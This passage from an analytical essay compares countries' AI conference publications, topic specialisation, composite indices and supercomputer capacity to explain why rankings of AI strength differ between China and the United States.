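These disclosures could help analysts identify who works at the frontier, but they mostly concern safety rather than discoveries. The California law also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that. A list based on this threshold could miss a company that makes a strong model with less computation, and it would leave out nearly every university.

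### Why the rankings differ

No published study appears to correlate conference output with the capability of a country's or company's later models. The four places in the first table can't fill that gap. Ranking them by papers and by supercomputer capacity gives the same order except that China and the United States swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.8 (where 1 means the same order). Two random orderings of four places would agree at least that well one time in six, so even a correlation this high is weak evidence. It also doesn't show that the two measures put different countries first.

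A larger study would have to account for secrecy. If the most successful companies publish less as their models improve, the number of papers and model capability could be negatively correlated even if good research produces good models.

The rankings may differ because they measure different things. NeurIPS papers cover many subjects, while most of the best-known models work with language. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) analysed 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each country, it divided each topic's share of the country's papers by that topic's share of the world's papers. By this measure, China specialised in computer vision and older statistical methods, and the United States in a wider range of topics, including language and robotics. China could therefore publish more AI papers overall without publishing more on the methods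 behind chatbots, although its specialities may have changed since 2021.

Indices that combine several measures still rank countries differently. Haag compares four indices of countries' AI or technological strength, and China's rank ranges from second in Stanford's to 30th in the International Monetary Fund's. The indices include different indicators and weight them differently, so a country's rank depends largely on what the designers consider important.

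A time lag could also explain the difference. Students who publish at NeurIPS may need several years to join a company and help build a leading model. In 2022, NeurIPS had 0.67 authors working in China for each one working in the United States. By 2025 that ratio had risen to 1.16, while China had 0.6 notable models for each American one, close to the 2022 author ratio. This is only one comparison, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

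If there is a lag of about three years, China should overtake the United States in notable models by around 2028. If computing power matters more, the United States should stay ahead as long as it has far more hardware. According to the Federal Reserve's data, American organisations had plans that would raise the country's known supercomputer capacity to about seven times its July 2025 level by the end of 2026. Those plans may be delayed, and the data leave out China's plans because too little is known about them.
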